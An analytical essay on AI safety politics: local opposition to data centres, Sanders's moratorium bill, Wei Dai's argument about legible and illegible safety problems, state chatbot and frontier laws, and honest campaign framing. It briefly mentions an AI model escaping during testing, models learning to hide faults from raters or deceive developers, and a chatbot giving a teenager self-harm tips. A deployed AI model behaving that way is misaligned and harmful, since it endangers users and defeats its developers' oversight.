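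More than half of the ballot measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mahoney (2026) in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Residents usually start an initiative where opposition is already strong, so the fact that data centres lost 40 of 41 votes exaggerates how hostile the average American town is to them. Still, 76% of voters in an NBC exit poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

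In the same poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But people asked about one issue at a time can call several of them major, and the economy still came first in the AP Voter Poll, so the 56% figure doesn't mean that AI decided the election.

Opponents of data centres worry most often about water, electricity bills, noise, air pollution and the loss of farmland or open country. Understanding AI notes that water is the reason local opponents give most often, although data centres use little of it compared with farms and factories. Concern about electricity bills is better founded because utilities sometimes pass the cost of new power lines on to all their customers. Mahoney connects the campaigns with a longer fight by Black communities against polluting industry, including the gas-powered site that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis.

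Opposition to a local data centre is much easier to organise than a protest about superintelligence, as the meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, shows. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting about a billion-dollar data centre, and over a hundred spoke against it until after two in the morning. "Normally we have like three people at our meetings," the commission's vice chair told the crowd. The township has about 8,000 residents. If only 200 of them came, that was 2.5% of the population. Even if everyone at the March protest in San Francisco had lived in the city, the share of residents attending would have been about a hundredth of that.

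Howell's residents could drive past the field at issue and expected their bills to rise, and an official body had the power to reject the project. The township soon imposed a six-month moratorium, and the developer withdrew. Stopping the project didn't require a new device, action by Congress or China's cooperation. Understanding AI cites figures from the news site Heatmap showing that local opposition preceded the cancellation of more than 25 projects across the country in 2025. About 40% of projects that faced local opposition were eventually cancelled.

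Concreteness probably helped local opponents, but so did the limited resistance from AI companies. Masley thinks the companies mostly don't bother to fight local opposition because they can build somewhere else. After withdrawing from Matthews, North Carolina, one developer proposed a similar project about a hundred miles north. Opponents have had less success at higher levels of government, where a defeat would hurt the industry more. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it, according to MultiState.

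Politicians who approve a data centre can lose office over it, while no American politician seems to have lost office for ignoring the risk of losing control of AI. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

### Should AI safety campaigners join in?

Campaigners who worry about loss of control disagree about whether to join the fight against data centres. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants them to "run full speed ahead" towards people worried about data centres, children and jobs. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says that existential risk is his main concern, but that AI safety campaigners have to approach it through other issues. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it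 finds allies. McCoy thinks lost jobs and data centres stem from the same problem, which is that a few unaccountable people have too much power.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a broad movement to drop existential risk when the time comes to write a law. He thinks that the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could damage both.

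There are already signs of strain. In a North Carolina primary, a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed the opponent of a candidate Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed. The labour journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

Masley, who also worries about AI risk, thinks the campaign against data centres is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centres elsewhere. Even ten such bans would add up to only about four days:

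10 × 10 hours = 100 hours ≈ 4 days

The effect could be larger if companies ran out of places to build. Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, according to Stanciuc. But Masley points out that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and to his knowledge no local campaign had blocked any of them. Blocking other data centres would mostly make existing models slower and more expensive to use.

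He also worries that voters will see a ban on data centres as the toughest position on AI and won't ask for anything more. The experiments on carbon taxes make this plausible, since offering people an easier policy reduced their support for a harder one. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens with AI policy. A researcher could tell half of a group of voters that their state had just paused data centres, then ask everyone how much they support safety rules for AI models.

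How much opponents of data centres care about AI itself is also unclear. Masley cites a Heatmap poll in which very few people gave reasons related to AI safety. The AI Policy Institute's survey is more encouraging. In it, 57% of voters chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when its AI systems would have to follow safety rules.

That 19-point fall is surprising if people care only about water and electricity, because the rules didn't mention either. But the rules did include job protections such as retraining, and some people may have just picked what sounded like a compromise. The institute's claim that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans accept a data centre with guardrails is misleading, because those people could choose only between a data centre with rules and one without. When they could also refuse the data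 centre, 47% chose the one with rules.

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to address both the risks of AI and the harms of data centres in one campaign. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March 2026, would stop the construction of AI data centres nationwide, including any above 20 megawatts with the dense or liquid-cooled equipment that AI typically needs. The bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Construction could resume only after Congress had required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers, and dealt with electricity bills and pollution.

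Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Add Up*, argued that the bill's sponsors started with the moratorium and then collected enough fears to build support for it. This argument has some merit. A contributor to Asterisk observed that Sanders's public statement led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs, although the bill quotes warnings about extinction. But most laws need supporters with different motives, and a bill can be sound even if people back it for reasons its sponsors care less about.

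Carson has instead used the moratorium as a warning. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that if the White House fails to get the limited rules it wants, "plan B is Bernie at the moment". An advocate who prefers safety standards can benefit from the threat of a moratorium without campaigning for one.

Masley accepts that he could be wrong if local opposition leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls. The Sanders bill would impose a national moratorium and ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws. Gina Hinojosa promised a different kind of moratorium in her successful campaign for governor of Texas. It would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, so Texas could meet every condition without doing anything about how companies train or test AI.

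## Can a concrete framing direct effort to the wrong problem?

Like the moratorium promised in Texas, AI safety research could deal with every problem on a list and leave a worse one unsolved. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, argues that solving the problems everyone understands might even make a catastrophe more likely.

### Wei Dai's argument

A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. A model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon is a legible problem at most AI companies. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues roughly as follows:

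1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or let others release one, while a problem they understand remains unsolved.
2. They may well release it with an illegible problem unsolved, because they don't see the problem.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle and brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems.

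Dai concludes that work on very legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it.

If a concrete framing can direct effort to the wrong problem, attempts to make AI risk concrete could do the same. Laboratory demonstrations and numerical thresholds make particular problems easier to understand, and those problems then tend to attract funding. Governments have already spent heavily on missile defence, a vivid remedy whose value is disputed.

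A made-up example shows when the argument works. Suppose a company's AI has one problem its leaders know about and one they don't. Researchers would normally solve the known problem in five years, or in two with extra funding. Each year they also have a 10% chance of solving the hidden problem. Releasing the AI with the hidden problem unsolved carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, and releasing it with the known problem unsolved carries a separate 30% chance.

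| What the leaders do | Risk without extra funding | Risk with extra funding |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the known problem is solved | 30% | 41% |
| Release the AI in two years regardless | 58% | 41% |

If the leaders wait, the funding costs researchers three years of work on the hidden problem:

without funding: 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.30

with funding: 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.41

If the leaders won't wait, the funding removes a danger and costs no time. It does more harm than good only if the chance that they would wait is above about 62%:

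(0.5835 − 0.405) ÷ (0.5835 − 0.2952) ≈ 0.62

The result also depends on whether anyone uses the extra time. If researchers have only a 2% chance per year of solving the hidden problem, the threshold rises to about 85%. Dai thinks illegible problems are badly neglected. That is a good reason to move researchers onto them, but it also means that delay alone achieves less.

### Would leaders really wait?

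Several people who replied to Dai doubted that understanding a problem makes leaders hold back an AI system. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay a release. That keeps the argument valid but makes its conclusion much narrower. For example, Dai had felt uneasy when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic. A commenter replied that Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model over flaws in the document describing how it should behave. If so, improving that document would make the model safer without making it arrive any sooner.

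Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model after the Hugging Face attack. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration opposes state rules for the most capable models but has restricted or delayed the release of some of them on national-security grounds. So leaders do sometimes hold back, at least once a problem is obvious. But the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, and delaying a release doesn't protect anyone from a model that escapes before it is released.

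Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training models on human ratings of their answers, has argued that work on legible problems can help with illegible ones. As Dai summarises the argument, researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that solving legible problems tends to make illegible ones worse. His main example is training on human ratings, presumably because a model that learns to please its raters may also learn to hide its faults from them.

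Wentworth was nevertheless suspicious of any argument that we shouldn't do something good because other people will respond badly. He suggested, without fully endorsing it, that it might be better to "go solve the actual problem part". Here that could mean working on the hidden problem, or on leaders' willingness to release AI without solving it. Someone making this reply can accept everything Dai says about leaders and still deny that this problem should be left unsolved because solving it will hasten release. In the example, the reply is strongest when hardly anyone is working on the hidden problem.

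Dai thought the same reasoning would excuse people who make AI more capable, since they also hope that others will take care of safety. Wentworth saw a difference, because those people are directly building something dangerous.

Others questioned whether the illegible problems are important. Dai at first gave no examples, saying readers would dismiss any real one. A second post, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists many, including that AI could corrupt people's values by giving them enormous power. Some may be serious, but a commenter suspected that others had been neglected for good reason, and that many could wait until people had built a powerful AI that still let them correct it.

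Dai agrees with critics that making a hidden problem legible is valuable, and calls it almost as good as solving the problem. But it is almost as good only if leaders hold back an AI when they understand its problems. Someone who thinks leaders would release the AI anyway should also expect less from making problems legible.

Even loss of control may be too legible for Dai's purposes. If campaigners persuade the public that it is the only serious danger, a technical breakthrough could remove the public's reason for caution while other problems remain. In the second post, Dai suggests telling decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so they shouldn't release an AI just because the visible ones have been solved. This is good advice if Dai is right, but the warning is very abstract.

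### Do rules for chatbots lead to rules against catastrophe?

Campaigners who start with jobs or children, the themes that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' message rankings, often hope to create demand for rules against catastrophe too. Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then moving to the Hugging Face attack and finally to future catastrophes. That order worked in its focus groups, but the participants heard the whole sequence in one sitting. Legislatures might act on the current problems and go no further.

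Concern about a concrete harm may not draw effort away from a more abstract risk. In 2025, California and New York each passed a law on companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, personal conversations with users, and a law on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Concern about companion chatbots probably didn't create the demand for a frontier law, though, because California's legislature had already passed a frontier bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

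In 2026, states passed more laws on companion chatbots than on frontier AI. Legislators introduced more than 100 companion chatbot bills and passed 14, in eight states under Republican control and six under Democratic control, as Babwah Brennen reports. Only Illinois passed a full frontier AI law. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Connecticut copied one small part of the California and New York laws, the protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

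The table combines the 12 states listed in Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) with the three frontier states in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | Frontier law | No frontier law |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot law | 2 (California and New York) | 10 |
| No companion chatbot law | 1 (Illinois) | 37 |

Two of the 12 states with a chatbot law, California and New York, also have a frontier law (17%), compared with one of the other 38 states (3%). That difference could be chance. If three of the 50 states had passed frontier laws at random, at least two of them would have been among the 12 about 14% of the time. California and New York also have Democratic legislatures and large technology industries, which could explain both kinds of law. The other ten states passed their chatbot laws only in 2026, so they have had little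 time to pass a frontier law too.

Federal policy probably affected what states chose to regulate. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to draft a proposal for overriding state AI laws. The order's exemptions include child safety and data centre infrastructure (Stanford CIS, 2025). MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) suggests that federal pressure discouraged other AI laws, while the exemption made it easier to pass laws protecting children. Legislators may therefore have chosen to regulate chatbots because those laws were safer from federal override, even if voters also wanted rules for frontier models.

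The evidence of substitution is clearer in Congress. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating a deal to pass several online safety bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, in exchange for blocking state AI regulation for three years. If the block covered state laws on frontier AI, concern about children would have helped to suspend rules meant to prevent catastrophe.

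By September, senators were discussing a draft that would let the government block unsafe models while still overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But Coxon's warning about catastrophe seems to have done more to start these talks than concern about children did.

That month, California passed 13 more laws to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. That law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it, although the company had reportedly lobbied to weaken New York's frontier law.

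The Raine law could protect many teenagers, but complying with it would not show whether a model had learned to deceive its developers. If the public came to treat child safety as the test of a responsible AI company, a company could pass that test and face less pressure over its most capable models, which would be a political version of what Dai fears.

Chatbot laws could still help later, because legislators could extend their procedures to frontier models more easily than they could start from nothing. The Raine law requires safety plans, and in July California was considering a bill that would require companies to assess companion chatbots' risks before release. By October, however, none of the ten states with only a chatbot law had extended its rules to frontier models.

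Even if concern about children did persuade people that AI could cause extinction, they might not make it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, described by Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% called AI one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and did not rank AI that highly, only about 2% did both:

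expect extinction: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% put AI in their top two

don't expect it: (6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 27) ≈ 5% put AI in their top two

These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made very little difference to voters' priorities.

### What voters mean by losing control

*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is a more encouraging account by a volunteer who canvassed in Manhattan in spring 2026 for Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. The volunteer told voters that "we could lose control over it" and that companies didn't know how their own AI worked. About 90% of the voters stayed for the full conversation, and the volunteer had four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. The volunteer had seen nothing similar in about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020.

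That experience makes the comparison with earlier campaigns more useful, but the volunteer judged which conversations were persuasive. Many of these voters had also stopped to read a leaflet before the conversation began. The volunteer thought the approach would work best with college-educated voters.

A critic replied that most voters probably use "losing control" differently, to mean that companies, governments and employers decide how to use AI and ordinary people have no say. The critic compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers are worried about "the UFO problem" and concludes that the astronomers believe in alien spaceships, when they are worried that other people believe in them.

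The critic is probably right about some voters, but not all. Another commenter found that people usually ask both whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world, but take the job question more seriously. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of people what they mean by the phrase.

The difference affects which remedy would satisfy them. Someone who objects to an employer's power over AI might want stronger unions or a say in how their workplace uses it. Testing models for deception wouldn't help much with that, because a model that passed every test could still replace them.

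The volunteer thinks this matters less than it seems, because allies can want the same policy for different reasons. The enthusiasts and the astronomers might both want better telescopes. But the volunteer expects the alliance to split if a complete halt to AI development becomes realistic, because a halt would now cause a recession. Voters worried about jobs would then have a good reason to oppose those worried about extinction.

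Misunderstandings can also make support look weaker than it is. *101 humans of New York on the risks of AI* describes a face-to-face survey in New York and New Jersey. Of the 96 people with an opinion on superhuman AI, only two wanted companies to develop it under current regulations or as fast as possible. Yet some people who said they hated AI would be much less likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI", apparently because they remembered "more powerful AI" and forgot "limits". At least one person thought "controls" meant politicians taking control of AI. A campaign that relies on such phrases needs to ask people what they think the phrases mean, as researchers did when they found that many Americans blamed global warming on spray cans.

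### Is it honest to lead with jobs and children?

Some advocates talk mainly about harms they consider less important than extinction. The best defence of this is that those harms, such as Adam Raine's death, are real. A parent who wants safer chatbots benefits from a law that requires them, whatever the campaigner's main motive. Campaigners of every kind choose the arguments that matter most to their audience. A doctor who thinks lung cancer is smoking's worst effect can still tell a teenager that smoking causes bad breath.

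The doctor's argument is honest because quitting smoking would help with both. Arguments about AI may not meet that condition. The volunteer in Manhattan thought that people tend to conflate a recession with the apocalypse, so once they are worried about mass unemployment, a canvasser can bring up "safety testing" even though it isn't directly relevant to unemployment. Everything the canvasser says could be true, and a voter could still easily leave thinking that safety testing would protect their job.

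Campaigners also mislead people when they appeal to concern about a harm but oppose what those people want done about it. The same volunteer called bans on AI in mental health "ill-advised" and considered bans on chatbots giving medical advice irrelevant to existential risk. People with those views can still campaign on chatbot suicides, but they should tell worried parents which protections they would support. Otherwise the parents may help elect someone who votes against the protections they want.

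Campaigners don't have to list all their motives, but it's reasonable to disclose the main one if it would change the listener's mind about the policy. A parent who supports parental alerts probably wouldn't care that the campaigner is more worried about extinction, but a worker who supports a pause to save jobs might care a lot if the campaigner would support ending it once models were safe enough to replace everyone.

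People's reactions to the second script Engagious tested suggest that being open about extinction may not hurt campaigners much, but focus groups can't show whether it would gain or lose votes.
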